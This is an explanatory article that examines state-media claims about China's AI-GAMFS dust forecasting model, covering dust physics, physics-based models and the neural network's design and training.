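# China's AI sand and dust forecasts and the claim of a hundredfold speed-up

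## What did People's Daily report in June 2026?

On 4 June 2026 People's Daily (人民日报), the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, reported in *人工智能模型提升沙尘预报精准度（新场景新动能）* (2026) that an artificial intelligence model used for dust forecasting works more than 100 times faster than traditional ones and that travellers in the northwest receive accurate dust forecasts. Sand and dust storms recur in northern China, mostly between March and May, when cold air pushes south across the deserts of inland Asia. Forecasters have long relied on computer models that calculate the motion of the air and the dust in it. Since 2025 they have also used the model in the report, the AI-driven Global Aerosol-Meteorology Forecasting System (AI-GAMFS), which predicts dust, smoke and other airborne particles worldwide for the next five days.

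The China Meteorological Administration's (中国气象局) yearly bulletin on the atmosphere, *大气环境气象公报* (2026), reports 17 dust events in 2025, compared with an average of 13 a year over the previous decade. The strongest, from 10 to 14 April, spread dust over more than 4.48 million square kilometres and as far south as the tropical island of Hainan. Observers at Hotan, in southern Xinjiang, recorded dust on 321 days of the year.

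### The claims of 4 June

The best-known claim, a speed-up of "over 100 times", is a ratio of computing times. According to People's Daily, a traditional model needs a large computer cluster and several hours for one global forecast, and usually runs two to four times a day. AI-GAMFS completes a global run in 36 seconds on graphics processors, the chips that most AI programs use. The headline in the newspaper's Japanese edition, *AIを活用した黄砂予報、処理速度が100倍以上向上* (2026), refers explicitly to processing speed.

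On the model's record, Duan Haixia, a chief expert at the Lanzhou Institute of Arid Meteorology in Gansu province, told People's Daily that in a little over half a year the institute had forecast more than ten large dust events across northern China "fairly accurately". The state news agency Xinhua published its own story that evening, *AI empowers China's sandstorm forecasting with speed and precision* (2026), which left out the word "fairly".

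More than ten is close to the total number of events. The China Meteorological Administration lists three for November and December 2025. There was at least one more in February. *我国沙尘天气呈次数减少、强度减弱趋势* (Gao and Huang, 2026), a report based on information from the national forestry authority, gives eight for the spring of 2026. If Duan counted events the same way, the model missed very few. But Duan gave no number for misses or false alarms, and did not explain how close a forecast had to be to count as fairly accurate.

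Duan also said the model, which forecasts three to five days ahead, is 10–30% more accurate than advanced international systems at predicting the total amount of aerosol (particles suspended in the air) and dust near the ground. People's Daily did not name the systems or say how accuracy was measured, so the figure cannot be checked without the research behind it.

The newspaper credited the gain to "coupling", meaning that the model treats particles and weather together. Wind determines how much dust leaves the ground and how far it goes, while rain and humidity affect how fast it settles. Dust in turn blocks sunlight and can help clouds form. People's Daily wrote that most traditional models calculate particles and weather separately. The model's developers drew a less sharp contrast. In *Advancing global aerosol forecasting with artificial intelligence*, Gui, Zhang and colleagues (2024)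 describe the leading European and American systems as coupling a weather model with a model of atmospheric chemistry.

The claim about the public is based mainly on one traveller, Ding Tingting, a university student on a trip through Gansu with friends. She received accurate forecasts of blowing sand and floating dust, along with advice to carry masks and scarves and a reminder to drivers to control their speed, and she found the forecasts reassuring. People's Daily did not trace these messages to the AI model. The Lanzhou institute says it sends the model's output to the provincial forecasting office, which uses it as one reference for the final forecast.

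Duan described other uses, such as warning people with allergies early and predicting when hospitals will see more patients with breathing problems. Xinhua described these health alerts as something the system already does, but neither outlet gave an example. People's Daily presented other applications, such as maintaining power lines and timing irrigation, as hopes for the future.

All of this comes from state media and from people with a stake in the model. People's Daily quoted Duan and a colleague, Lei Yuhong, who both use it. Xinhua quoted Duan and Gui Ke, who helped build it. Neither quoted an outside forecaster. That is no reason to disbelieve them, and some of what they said rests on published research. It does mean that three claims need testing against other evidence:

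- **Speed:** the model is over 100 times faster than traditional models.
- **Accuracy:** its forecasts are better than those of leading international systems.
- **Usefulness:** people in the northwest get better warnings because of it.

### Who built the model, and when

People's Daily described an AI model for coupled aerosol and weather forecasting from researcher Che Huizheng's team, without using the name AI-GAMFS. Xinhua's story uses the name and mentions the same 36-second figure and the same Lanzhou institute.

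Che's group works at the Chinese Academy of Meteorological Sciences in Beijing, a research body of the China Meteorological Administration. Gui Ke and Zhang Xutao share first authorship of the 2024 paper, and their co-authors include scientists at China's National Meteorological Center, at NASA and at universities in France, Spain and the United States. Their global model divides the world into cells about 50 kilometres across and gives values every three hours for 12 aerosol quantities and 42 weather quantities.

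The Lanzhou Institute of Arid Meteorology belongs to the same administration but did not build AI-GAMFS. Its staff adapt the output for the northwest by downscaling, which means deriving a finer map, here with 5-kilometre cells, from a coarse one. Press accounts have confused the two teams. *Novel system tracks sandstorms precisely*, a China Daily report (Hu and Ma, 2025), credited the model to the Lanzhou institute and described the institute as part of the Beijing academy. The distinction matters because a good score for the 50-kilometre global forecast does not show that the 5-kilometre regional map is equally good.

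Work on the model began in May 2024, according to the China Meteorological Administration's notice *World's First AI-driven Global Aerosol-Meteorology Forecasting System launched*. Gui and colleagues released their paper as a preprint in December 2024, before a journal had reviewed it. On 4 July 2025 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, announced in *AI-driven Global Aerosol-Meteorology Forecasting System has been avaliable* (2025) that forecasters could reach the model through an international early-warning platform run from Beijing. By then the National Meteorological Centre and the weather services of 12 provinces and regions, including Gansu's, were using it, according to the same notice.

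The Lanzhou institute started its own trial later that year. People's Daily dates the start to the end of October 2025, while Hu and Ma, following China Central Television, give late November. Nature published the team's article on AI-GAMFS on 5 March 2026. The June press reports came after the trial's first spring dust season.

### What the forecasts measure

Aerosols are solid or liquid particles suspended in air. *全球首个气溶胶预报人工智能模型发布* (Liu and Wang, 2026) mentions desert dust, wildfire smoke, soot from boilers and engines, and particles that form in the air from gases. AI-GAMFS forecasts several kinds of aerosol, including dust, which it describes in two ways.

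Dust optical depth measures how much light dust blocks in a column of air from the ground to the top of the atmosphere. It has no unit. If the optical depth is τ, a beam of light travelling straight down keeps a fraction e^(−τ) of its strength, which is about 90% at a depth of 0.1 and 37% at a depth of 1. Satellites and ground instruments pointed at the sun can estimate optical depth, which makes it convenient for checking forecasts over large areas.

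Surface dust concentration is the mass of dust, in micrograms (millionths of a gram), in each cubic metre of air near the ground. This is closer to what people breathe. The two can differ because a plume three kilometres up dims the sun but may leave street-level air fairly clean.

PM10, the figure on most air-quality reports, is different from both. It is the measured mass of all particles up to 10 micrometres across, including dust, soot and sea salt. China's national average in 2025 was 48 micrograms per cubic metre. WMO reports that during that year's dust storms, hourly values passed 1,000 in parts of northern China and reached 3,000 to 4,000 in some areas. Most of that mass is dust in a severe storm, but much of it is other material on an ordinary day, so PM10 is an imperfect check on a dust forecast.

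A physics-based model, which the press reports call "traditional" or "numerical", is a program that solves equations for the motion of air and particles, step by step through time. Both it and AI-GAMFS start from an analysis, which is the best estimate of the atmosphere's present state. Forecasting centres make an analysis by combining observations with a physics-based model. In daily use, AI-GAMFS takes its analyses from GEOS-FP, a NASA system that produces them in near-real time.

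A reanalysis is a consistent series of such estimates for past decades. Che's group trained AI-GAMFS on 42 years of NASA's MERRA-2 reanalysis, which is the output of a physics-based system. The AI model still depends on a physics-based system for each new forecast.

Lead time is the interval between a forecast's starting state and the moment it describes. If a run starts from the state of the atmosphere at 22:30 Greenwich time on Monday, its forecast for 22:30 on Thursday has a lead time of 72 hours. Errors generally grow with lead time, so an accuracy figure means little without it.

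### China's grades of dust weather

Public forecasts in China mostly use grades instead of concentrations. The current national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Classification of sand and dust weather* (2025), took effect on 1 December 2025. It has five grades for places where visibility falls below 10 kilometres. Visibility here means the horizontal distance at which a person with normal sight can make out a dark object against the sky.

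| Grade | Wind | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Floating dust (浮尘) | Calm, or force 3 at most | Below 10 km |
| Blowing sand (扬沙) | Strong enough to lift dust on the spot | 1 to 10 km |
| Sandstorm (沙尘暴) | Strong | Below 1 km |
| Strong sandstorm (强沙尘暴) | Gale | Below 500 m |
| Extremely strong sandstorm (特强沙尘暴) | Violent gale | Below 50 m |

Some of these limits come from older sources than others. In April 2026, an analyst at the China Meteorological Administration gave the limits of 10 kilometres, 1 kilometre and 50 metres in a CCTV News (央视新闻) television explainer, *大范围沙尘天气影响北方 专家详解成因* (2026). The range for blowing sand comes from an older description by Japan's Ministry of the Environment (環境省). The 500-metre limit comes from an earlier national standard on sandstorm warnings, Niu, Zhou and colleagues (2012), *沙尘暴天气预警*. It is the least certain limit because the 2025 revision changed some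 of the visibility criteria.

The forecasts that Ding received were for floating dust and blowing sand, the two mildest grades. Floating dust has usually drifted in from elsewhere or stayed in the air after a storm, whereas blowing sand is dust that the wind is raising from the ground nearby.

The standard also grades whole events. Of the 17 in 2025, the China Meteorological Administration classed 11 as blowing sand, which is weaker than a sandstorm, three as sandstorms and three as strong sandstorms. All three events of November and December, the first of the Lanzhou trial, were blowing sand. Conditions in particular places can be worse than an event's overall grade. Jilantai in Inner Mongolia, for instance, had a strong sandstorm during the blowing-sand event of 26–28 November.

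Public warnings use a separate scale. Li (2026) reports in *China updates sandstorm alerts, lightning safety guidelines* that a standard announced in April 2026 sets four warning levels and extends warnings to floating dust and blowing sand.

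## Why is dust hard to forecast, and how do physics-based models do it?

Dust is hard to forecast because forecasters must predict both the wind and how much dust it will lift, which depends on soil conditions that few instruments measure. A gale that raises a dust storm from dry, bare ground may lift almost nothing from the same ground after rain.

### From the ground to the air and back

Wind rarely picks up fine dust directly, because particles a few micrometres across cling too strongly to each other and to larger grains for an ordinary wind to loosen them. Sand grains of about 75 to 100 micrometres move most easily, because smaller grains stick harder and larger ones weigh more. *The physics of wind-blown sand and dust* (Kok, Parteli and colleagues, 2012) describes how the moving sand then frees the dust.

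Once the wind passes a threshold, sand grains begin to hop along the ground, a motion called saltation. Each landing can knock more grains loose, so the number in motion multiplies until their drag slows the air near the surface. The hopping can then continue even if the wind drops to about 80% of that threshold.

Most fine dust lies in the soil as a coating on sand grains or in clumps 20 to 300 micrometres across. Hopping grains smash into the clumps, and some clumps hop too and break when they land. The broken clumps release dust, which turbulence carries upwards. Particles over about 20 micrometres soon drop out, while smaller ones can travel thousands of kilometres.

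Gravity and turbulence return most of the particles over 5 micrometres to the ground. Clouds and rain remove most of the smaller ones. Some act as seeds for droplets or ice crystals that later fall, and raindrops collect others. Particles under 2 micrometres typically stay in the air for one to two weeks, and larger ones for hours or days. A forecast for a city far downwind therefore depends on the wind, the rain and the sizes of the particles that left the desert.

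### What holds the soil down

Moisture raises the threshold because thin films and bridges of water bind the grains together. Soil that is one-tenth clay can hold about 1.8% water by volume without much effect. Above that amount, a formula common in atmospheric models multiplies the dry threshold by √(1 + 1.21d^0.68), where d is the excess water in percentage points. One percentage point of excess water raises the threshold by 49%.

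Plants and stones absorb part of the wind's force before it reaches the soil. With typical values in the formulas that Kok and colleagues review, one plant 10 centimetres wide and high on every square metre absorbs about half of the drag and raises the threshold by about a fifth. The arrangement of the plants also matters. In mesquite scrub, researchers found "streets" of bare soil between the bushes, where the wind could move sand more easily than if the plants were evenly scattered.

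Snow covers the soil, and rain can leave a crust that holds the soil together after it dries. Grazing and other disturbance can lower the threshold again. These conditions change from week to week, but many models treat the surface as fixed. *New Satellite-Driven Model Unlocks More Reliable Sand and Dust Storm Emission Predictions*, from UN-SPIDER, a United Nations programme on space data for disaster management, describes dEARTH, a model from a team coordinated by Cardiff University. The model updates the threshold from satellite images. For 2024, its worldwide estimates were lower than those of conventional models, by 69% for the area of moving sediment and 45% for the amount of material in motion. This comparison shows how much treating the surface as fixed matters, but not how accurate either estimate is.

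### How a small wind error becomes a large dust error

A standard formula for the flow of hopping sand, which Kawamura published in 1951 and many writers credit to White, is:

Q = C (ρ/g) u³ (1 + t/u)(1 − t²/u²)

Q is the mass of sand that crosses each metre of width per second, ρ is the density of the air, g is the acceleration due to gravity and C is a constant of about 2.6 to 2.8. The friction velocity, u, expresses the wind's drag on the ground as a speed, defined so that the drag on each square metre equals ρu². It is much lower than the wind speed on a weather map, but rises with it. The threshold, t, is the friction velocity below which sand stops hopping and Q falls to zero.

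Suppose t is 0.30 metres per second and a forecast gives u as 0.40 when the true value is 0.44. At the true value, u³ is 0.0852 instead of 0.0640, the first bracket is 1.682 instead of 1.750, and the second is 0.5351 instead of 0.4375. The product is therefore 0.0767 instead of 0.0490. A friction velocity 10% higher moves about 56% more sand, so the forecast underestimates the true flow by more than a third.

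Kok and colleagues prefer a newer law, in which the flow is proportional to t(u² − t²). Experiments have shown that grains strike the ground at about the same average speed however hard the wind blows, which the older formula does not allow for. The newer law reduces the rise in the example to 48%. Both make the flow most sensitive close to the threshold:

| Friction velocity rises by 10%, from | Extra sand, Kawamura's formula | Extra sand, newer law |
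|---|---|---|
| 0.32 to 0.352 m/s | 188% | 173% |
| 0.40 to 0.44 m/s | 56% | 48% |
| 0.80 to 0.88 m/s | 33% | 24% |

An error in the soil data can distort a dust forecast more than an error in the wind data. If one extra percentage point of soil moisture raised the threshold in the example by 49%, to about 0.45, neither wind would move any sand.

To calculate dust from sand flow, many models multiply Q by a "sandblasting efficiency". Field estimates of this efficiency run from 0.00001 to 0.01 per metre, a thousandfold range. It depends on the soil's clay content, its crusts and how firmly its clumps hold together, and maps of these properties are poor or missing for much of the world.

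Better maps do help. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the mechanisms of dust emission and transport based on observations*, used a version of GEOS-Chem, a physics-based model of atmospheric chemistry. Earlier researchers had replaced the model's constant values for clay and surface roughness with maps and revised other parts of its dust calculation. These changes cut its average underestimate of PM10 over China from 53% to 22%.

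### The weather behind East Asian dust

The Siberian High, a mass of cold, dense air, sits over Siberia and Mongolia in winter and early spring. When part of it surges south, strong winds blow along its leading edge, the cold front. The worst storms usually also involve a Mongolian cyclone, a large low-pressure system that forms over or near Mongolia. Its northwesterly winds can reach 18 metres per second near the ground. The greater the pressure difference between a nearby high and low, the stronger the wind between them.

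Zou and colleagues cite research that attributes more than half of the dust events in Mongolia and northern China to Mongolian cyclones alone, and the rest to cyclones combined with cold highs. *Mongolian Cyclone Intensification Reshapes Dust Activity in Northwest China*, a July 2026 preprint by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, attributes about 88% of severe dust storms in China to the cyclones.

Zhang and colleagues also find that the cyclones grew about 3% stronger between 2001 and 2025, and that their centres have moved about two degrees of latitude south since around 2020. The effect differs between deserts. The Alxa Plateau in western Inner Mongolia lies in the path of the cyclones' northwesterly winds, and the amount of dust there rose from 0.23 to 0.28 grams per square metre after 2019. Mountains shelter the Taklimakan Desert in Xinjiang, where dust fell from 0.63 to 0.57 grams. Local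 winds raise most of the Taklimakan's dust, so a forecaster cannot rely on the same warning signs in both places.

Drought makes dust storms more likely by limiting plant growth. WMO attributes a rare summer dust storm over Beijing and northern China in June 2024 largely to poor plant growth in Mongolia after a hot, dry spring. But severe storms have returned since 2021 even though northern China has become greener. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that wind matters more than plant cover, and wind accounted for over 60% of the weight in their statistical model of dust. However, the model is based on associations, and it may not fully separate the effects of wind, rain and plant growth because they tend to vary together.

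Researchers also disagree about how much East Asian dust comes from Mongolia and how much from China, which affects where forecasters most need accurate soil maps. In one estimate that Zhang and colleagues cite, Mongolia produced about 53% of the dust in recent years and 62% in 2022. In another, China produced nearly 75% in the springs of 2018 to 2020.

### The storm of April 2025

On 10 April 2025, PM10 was below 200 micrograms per cubic metre in most of China. The Siberian High lay on Mongolia's northwestern border. The next day it moved south and strengthened to more than 1,036 hectopascals. A Mongolian cyclone with a central pressure below 996 hectopascals formed over eastern Inner Mongolia, and northerly winds of more than 10 metres per second blew between the two systems.

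In western Inner Mongolia, PM10 rose from about 100 micrograms per cubic metre that morning to more than 1,900 at 17:00 Beijing time. Particles under 2.5 micrometres made up only about a fifth of the mass, which points to desert dust rather than smoke or city pollution. In Zou and colleagues' simulation, dust emissions in the region increased from under 150 to over 400 micrograms per square metre per second in eight hours, and dust rose above 3.6 kilometres.

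The dust reached the Yangtze basin on 12 April, where PM10 exceeded 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre, and Hainan on 13 April, after crossing 20 degrees of latitude. Dust storms in March 2021 and April 2023 had started in the same region with similar strength, but neither got that far. In 2025 the cyclone lay about five degrees farther south and kept strengthening, so the north wind persisted. A belt of rain was also moving south across eastern China. The dust stayed behind the rain, which washed little of it out.

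Drought's role is less clear. Zou and colleagues conclude that persistent drought and strong winds set off the storm. In one comparison with the 30-year average, the source region had drier soil and 25 millimetres less rain than normal from January to April. In a second, rain and soil moisture were close to normal, and only the warmth and the wind were unusual. The two comparisons use different, partly overlapping areas, which may explain why they disagree. Wind is the better-supported cause because it was unusually strong in both.

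Accounts also differ on where the dust came from. WMO describes it as moving down from Mongolia, while Zou and colleagues place the source in western Inner Mongolia, on the Chinese side of the border. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates of the economic loss in China that range from 80 million to 3.5 billion yuan.

The simulation reproduced the dust's path better than the amount that reached Hainan. Zou and colleagues report simulated dust above 20 micrograms there, but measured PM10 above 200 in one passage and above 300 in another. The comparison is inexact because PM10 includes other particles and all of these figures are lower bounds, but the gap is wide. The model's cells were more than 200 kilometres across, too large to show a narrow plume.

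### What a physics-based dust model computes

A physics-based model divides the air into a grid of boxes. At each time step, a dust model does the following:

1. It updates the weather in every box: wind, temperature, pressure, humidity, cloud and rain.
2. For each patch of ground, it compares the friction velocity with the threshold and, where the wind is strong enough, adds dust to the lowest layer of air.
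3. It moves the dust between boxes with the wind and mixes it up and down with turbulence.
4. It removes the dust that settles out or that clouds and rain capture.
5. In some models, it then adjusts the sunlight, heat and clouds for the dust that remains.

The China Meteorological Administration's *Characteristics of Asian Sand and Dust Storm Prediction System* (2025) describes a model that entered service on 16 June 2025. The model divides the air it covers into about 12.3 million boxes, each 0.15 degrees wide, or about 17 kilometres from north to south, in 49 layers up to a height of 35 kilometres. It advances the forecast 100 seconds at a time, so a seven-day forecast takes 6,048 steps.

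Particles add to this work because the model has to track each size separately. Large grains settle fast and small ones hardly at all, so treating all dust as one size would put the plume in the wrong place. CUACE/Dust, an earlier Chinese model, sorts dust into 12 size classes and must repeat the transport and removal calculations for each class in every box. A full aerosol forecast also includes smoke, soot, sulfate and sea salt, along with the chemical reactions that turn gases into particles.

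CUACE/Dust saves time by leaving out several processes, such as particles sticking together in the air. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2008) explain in *Development and evaluation of an operational SDS forecasting system for East Asia* that these processes matter little for coarse desert dust. In 2008 the model's grid had about 139,000 boxes, each 108 kilometres wide, stacked in 24 layers. The 2025 model has nearly 90 times as many boxes.

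### How observations set the starting state

A forecast of dust already in the air can only be as good as the analysis it starts from. Forecasters make the analysis through data assimilation, which corrects a recent forecast with measurements. In the simplest case, with one place and one number, the corrected value is:

corrected value = forecast + K × (measurement − forecast)

K lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the measurement is more reliable relative to the forecast. The formula is K = e²/(e² + m²), where e is the forecast's typical error and m is the measurement's. Suppose the model gives 400 micrograms, a monitor shows 800 and the model's typical error is twice the monitor's. K is then 0.8 and the corrected value is 720 micrograms. A real system does this for the whole grid at once and spreads each correction to neighbouring boxes.

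CUACE/Dust combined ground measurements with dust readings from a Chinese weather satellite. The 2025 model uses data from monitors that measure PM10 and particles under 2.5 micrometres. Chinese cities have many of these monitors, but the monitors miss plumes that pass overhead. CALIPSO, a satellite that researchers widely used to study the height of dust layers, stopped working in August 2023. *Developments in Monitoring and Multi-Model Applications of Dust Weather* (An, 2026) describes a Chinese system that combines satellites, radar, ground stations and lidar, which uses laser pulses to locate particles at different heights.

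Measurements cannot correct a forecast for dust that has not yet left the ground. A forecast started on the morning of 10 April 2025 would have begun with fairly clean air over most of China, so its success would have depended on the wind it predicted for the following afternoon and on the model's soil data.

### The Asian dust centre in Beijing

Because dust crosses borders, WMO set up the Sand and Dust Storm Warning Advisory and Assessment System in 2007, through which countries share forecasts and observations. *Ahead of the Storm* (Basart, 2026) dates the system's Asian centre to 2008. The China Meteorological Administration hosts it in Beijing. WMO has also formally designated the Beijing and Barcelona centres as specialised centres that issue routine dust forecasts.

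WMO's *Technical Report on Asian Regional Centre* (2015) describes the three national models that the centre first compared. The details below date from that year, and the agencies have since changed their models.

| Model | Agency | Area | How it treats dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUACE/Dust | China Meteorological Administration | Asia and eastern Europe | 12 size classes; soil data that include measurements from nine major deserts in China |
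| MASINGAR | Japan Meteorological Agency | World | 10 size classes; emission depends on friction velocity, soil type, soil moisture, snow and plants |
| ADAM | Korea Meteorological Administration | Asia | Emission rises with the fourth power of friction velocity; plant cover from satellites |

ADAM's emissions depend on the fourth power of friction velocity, so a 10% error in friction velocity changes them by about 46%, close to the result of the newer sand law. MASINGAR already adjusts for moisture, snow and plants, so the criticism of fixed soil surfaces applies to it less than to some other models. The centre's group of models has grown since 2015, and the five physics-based models from it that Gui and colleagues tested AI-GAMFS against included SILAM, from the Finnish Meteorological Institute.

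Models that use different soil data and emission rules produce different forecasts. Zhou and colleagues cite a comparison of eight models on Asian dust episodes of the early 2000s, in which the results differed on how much dust left the ground, where it went and how high it rose. The Beijing centre now combines its members' forecasts. According to An, a machine-learning method that weights each model by its past performance improves the forecasts of dust near the ground, but An doesn't say by how much.

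Zhou and colleagues' results show how hard dust is to forecast. They tested CUACE/Dust on 31 dust events in the spring of 2006 and concluded that it had forecast most of them successfully. Yet its average threat score was only 0.31 a day ahead and 0.21 three days ahead. This score is the number of correct dust forecasts divided by the number of cases in which the model predicted dust, observers or satellites detected it, or both. The team scored each map square, about 100 kilometres across, separately, so a storm forecast slightly out of place counted as a miss on one side and a false alarm on the other. The Lanzhou institute's count of whole events is a much looser test, which a model could pass with a low threat score.

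A storm from the Gobi Desert covered southern Mongolia and northern China from 20 to 22 February 2026, during the Lunar New Year holiday, and cut visibility to below 200 metres in places. Basart writes that the Beijing centre forecast it accurately several days ahead. By then the centre had an AI system as well as its physics-based models, and she does not say which model did best.

The two kinds are also becoming less distinct. The programme of the China Meteorological Administration's *International Workshop on Sand and Dust Storm Early Warning* (2025), a meeting in Inner Mongolia of the centre's members, lists a talk on Fengqing-Dust, a dust model that can take its winds directly from an AI weather forecast.

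### Do traditional models separate dust from weather?

People's Daily wrote that most traditional models calculate aerosols and weather separately, and some do. For example, Zou and colleagues used GEOS-Chem to move dust through winds and rain taken from NASA's GEOS-FP system, so the dust could not affect the weather.

Several leading systems instead calculate dust and weather together. Zhou and colleagues built CUACE/Dust with "online coupling", meaning that the dust calculation runs inside a weather model, and it was already producing daily forecasts in the mid-2000s. Japan's MASINGAR runs together with a global model of the atmosphere, and the leading European and American systems also couple dust and weather. The newspaper's statement is therefore misleading as a description of the models that AI-GAMFS competes with.

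A narrower version of the People's Daily claim may hold. Coupling can run only from weather to dust. Zhou and colleagues list what the weather model passes to the dust calculation, including wind, turbulence, cloud, rain and soil moisture, but they describe no effect of the dust on sunlight or clouds. If People's Daily meant that many traditional models leave out this return effect, it was partly right, though it gave no count of models to support the word "most".

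## How does the AI model produce a five-day forecast?

AI-GAMFS feeds a snapshot of the world's weather and aerosols into a neural network, which calculates the snapshot for a few hours later. That result becomes the next input, and this repeats until the forecast reaches five days. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Its constants, called parameters, come from training on past examples, whereas a physics-based model uses equations that scientists wrote.

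Unless otherwise noted, the technical details below come from the preprint that Gui and colleagues released in December 2024. The abstract of the Nature article, *Advancing operational global aerosol forecasting with machine learning* (2026), describes the same type of network, the same 42 years of training data and the same source of starting data, but the team may have changed some finer details before publication.

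### The snapshot

Each snapshot consists of 54 world maps, one for each quantity the model forecasts. Each map is a grid of 361 rows and 576 columns, and each cell spans 0.5 degrees of latitude and 0.625 degrees of longitude. A cell at the latitude of Lanzhou is about 56 kilometres on each side, which the team rounds to 50. A snapshot holds 54 × 361 × 576 values, or about 11.2 million.

| Group | Quantities | Maps |
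|---|---|---|
| Aerosol in the whole column of air | Optical depth of all aerosol together, and of dust, sulfate, soot, organic carbon and sea salt separately; the share of the total that comes from scattering | 7 |
| Aerosol near the ground | Concentrations of dust, sulfate, soot, organic carbon and sea salt | 5 |
| Weather near the ground | Temperature, humidity, eastward wind, northward wind, sea-level pressure, rain and snowfall | 6 |
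| Weather higher up | Temperature, humidity, eastward wind and northward wind, at nine levels | 36 |

The nine levels run from just above the sea surface to a height of about 9 kilometres. The preprint's method section and WMO both give a total of 54 variables. One sentence of the preprint gives 56, but the variables it lists, 12 for aerosol and 42 for weather, add up to 54.

The list of inputs leaves out much of what determines whether dust rises, including soil moisture, snow cover, plants and soil type. It includes rain, but only as the average rate over a single hour, and the network receives one snapshot at a time. If rain soaked the Gobi the day before, the network can detect this only through traces in the current humidity and temperature. A physics-based model can carry soil moisture forward from one step to the next.

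The input also lacks the height of the dust. It includes winds at nine levels, but dust only near the ground and as a total for the column. Two plumes with the same optical depth, one at 1 kilometre and the other at 4, may look almost the same in the input even though different winds will carry them. The network has to estimate the height indirectly, for example from how much of the dust is near the ground.

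### From 54 maps to 324 patches

The network compresses the maps, compares distant regions with each other, and then expands the result back to full size. The table shows the compression of one snapshot.

| Stage | Layers | Rows × columns |
|---|---|---|
| Starting snapshot | 54 | 361 × 576 |
| After adding the date and time | 60 | 361 × 576 |
| After padding | 60 | 576 × 576 |
| After the first convolution | 640 | 288 × 288 |
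| After three more rounds of convolution | 5,120 | 36 × 36 |

The program adds the hour, the day of the week and the day of the year, because sunlight, dust and pollution all follow cycles. It converts each into a sine and a cosine, which for the hour are sin(2π × hour/24) and cos(2π × hour/24). The times 22:30 and 01:30 are only three hours apart, but written as plain numbers, 22.5 and 1.5, they look far apart. The conversion gives −0.38 and 0.92 for 22:30, and 0.38 and 0.92 for 01:30, so the two times are close together. The six resulting values fill six extra layers.

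The model's input does not include the year or anything else that directly distinguishes a day in 1990 from one in 2025. Northern China has become greener since the training period began in 1980, but the model can account for such changes only as far as they show in the weather and aerosols of the input snapshot.

Padding adds 215 rows of filler to make the map square. Gui and colleagues say this deals with effects at the map's edges. It also makes each side 576 cells long, a number the network can halve four times without a remainder.

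A convolution slides a small window across the maps. At each position, it multiplies the values in the window by a set of weights and adds up the products. One set of weights might produce a high sum where the wind changes sharply, as at a cold front, and another might produce one where a plume ends. The first convolution produces 640 layers of these sums on a grid half as fine. Three more rounds each halve the grid's resolution again and double the number of layers.

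Each cell of the final 36 × 36 grid represents a block of 16 × 16 original cells, covering 8 degrees of latitude and 10 of longitude. The network reduces the block's 15,360 input values (60 layers × 256 cells) to 5,120, so it keeps a fairly detailed description of the block, although it no longer stores a value for each original cell.

The program then groups the compressed cells two by two, which gives 18 × 18 = 324 patches. Each covers 16 degrees of latitude, or about 1,800 kilometres from north to south. The network turns each patch into a single list of numbers and adds a code for its position. With this code, the network can treat the same wind differently over the Gobi and over the Atlantic, even though its inputs don't include a map of deserts.

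### How the network links distant places

The part of the network that works on the patches is a vision transformer, a design that computer scientists first developed for recognising images. Its main operation is self-attention, which updates each patch with information from all 324:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The network calculates three lists of numbers for every patch, called the query, the key and the value. Q, K and V are tables of these lists for all the patches. To find how relevant patch B is to patch A, the network multiplies A's query by B's key, number by number, and adds up the products. It divides the sum by √d, where d is the length of the key, so that longer lists do not automatically produce larger scores. The softmax function turns A's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The new description of A is the weighted average of all the values.

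In an invented example with only three patches, a patch over eastern China has a score of 2 for Mongolia, 1 for itself and 0 for Brazil. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. It then divides each by their sum, 11.11, so Mongolia gets 67% of the weight, eastern China 24% and Brazil 9%. The scores and weights would be different on a day with wind from the Pacific, whereas a convolution applies the same weights every day.

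AI-GAMFS has 14 layers of self-attention. Each layer has 16 heads, which compare patches using different weights, and each head scores all 104,976 ordered pairs of patches. After the attention step in each layer, a smaller network processes each patch separately. Both steps add their results to each patch's existing description instead of replacing it, so information from earlier layers is not lost.

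Long-range links matter more for this model than for a physics-based one because its steps are much longer. In one 100-second step of the China Meteorological Administration's 2025 dust model, a wind of 20 metres per second carries dust 2 kilometres, so each box needs information only from its neighbours. In AI-GAMFS's longest step, 12 hours, the same wind carries dust 864 kilometres, or about 15 cells. The wind also depends on distant conditions, such as the high and the cyclone that drove the April 2025 storm.

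Convolutions could handle much of the transport without self-attention, because by the last round of compression a window three cells wide spans more than 1,000 kilometres. Gui and colleagues give a good reason for using global attention, but they did not report a test of the network with the attention layers removed, so their preprint does not show how much accuracy those layers add.

After the last attention layer, the network puts the patches back together and enlarges the grid in four steps, doubling its width and height each time. The compressed data alone would locate the edge of a plume only roughly, so the network also uses skip connections, which carry detailed layers from the compression stage directly to the matching stage of the expansion. Engineers call this arrangement a U-Net because its diagram is shaped like a U. A final convolution removes the padding and produces the 54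 maps of the forecast.

Gui and colleagues warn that the enlargement can introduce errors in fine detail. They suggest replacing it with a method that adapts to the content of each area.

### Training on 42 years of weather

The team trained the network on the MERRA-2 reanalysis for 1980 to 2021, using eight snapshots a day, or roughly 120,000 in total. They set aside 2022 to compare ways of running the model and 2023 to compare it with other forecasting systems. Science & Technology Review (2026), a Chinese science magazine, gives the training years as 1980 to 2022, but the preprint reserves 2022 for testing.

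In training, the program gives the network a snapshot from MERRA-2, compares the network's output with the real next snapshot and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It measures the error as a mean absolute error:

error = (1/N) × Σ |forecast − MERRA-2|

N is the number of values in the snapshot, and Σ means the program adds up the differences for all of them, ignoring whether each is too high or too low. Before this, the team rescaled the data so that quantities with different units could be compared.

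The formula gives every map and cell equal weight. Only two of the 54 maps show dust, so dust contributes about 4% of the terms in the sum. Cells near the poles count as much as cells at the equator, although they cover far less ground. Training therefore improves the forecast for the whole atmosphere, of which dust over Asia is a very small part.

Mean absolute error can also favour cautious forecasts of rare events. Suppose that, on the available information, a place has a 40% chance of 1,000 micrograms of dust and a 60% chance of 50. A forecast of 50 has the lowest expected error, 0.4 × 950 = 380, but leaves out the storm altogether. Forecasting the average, 430, gives an expected error of 456, and forecasting 1,000 gives 570. A network trained to minimise this error could therefore underestimate storms that are possible but not likely, especially several days ahead, when the outcome is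 least certain.

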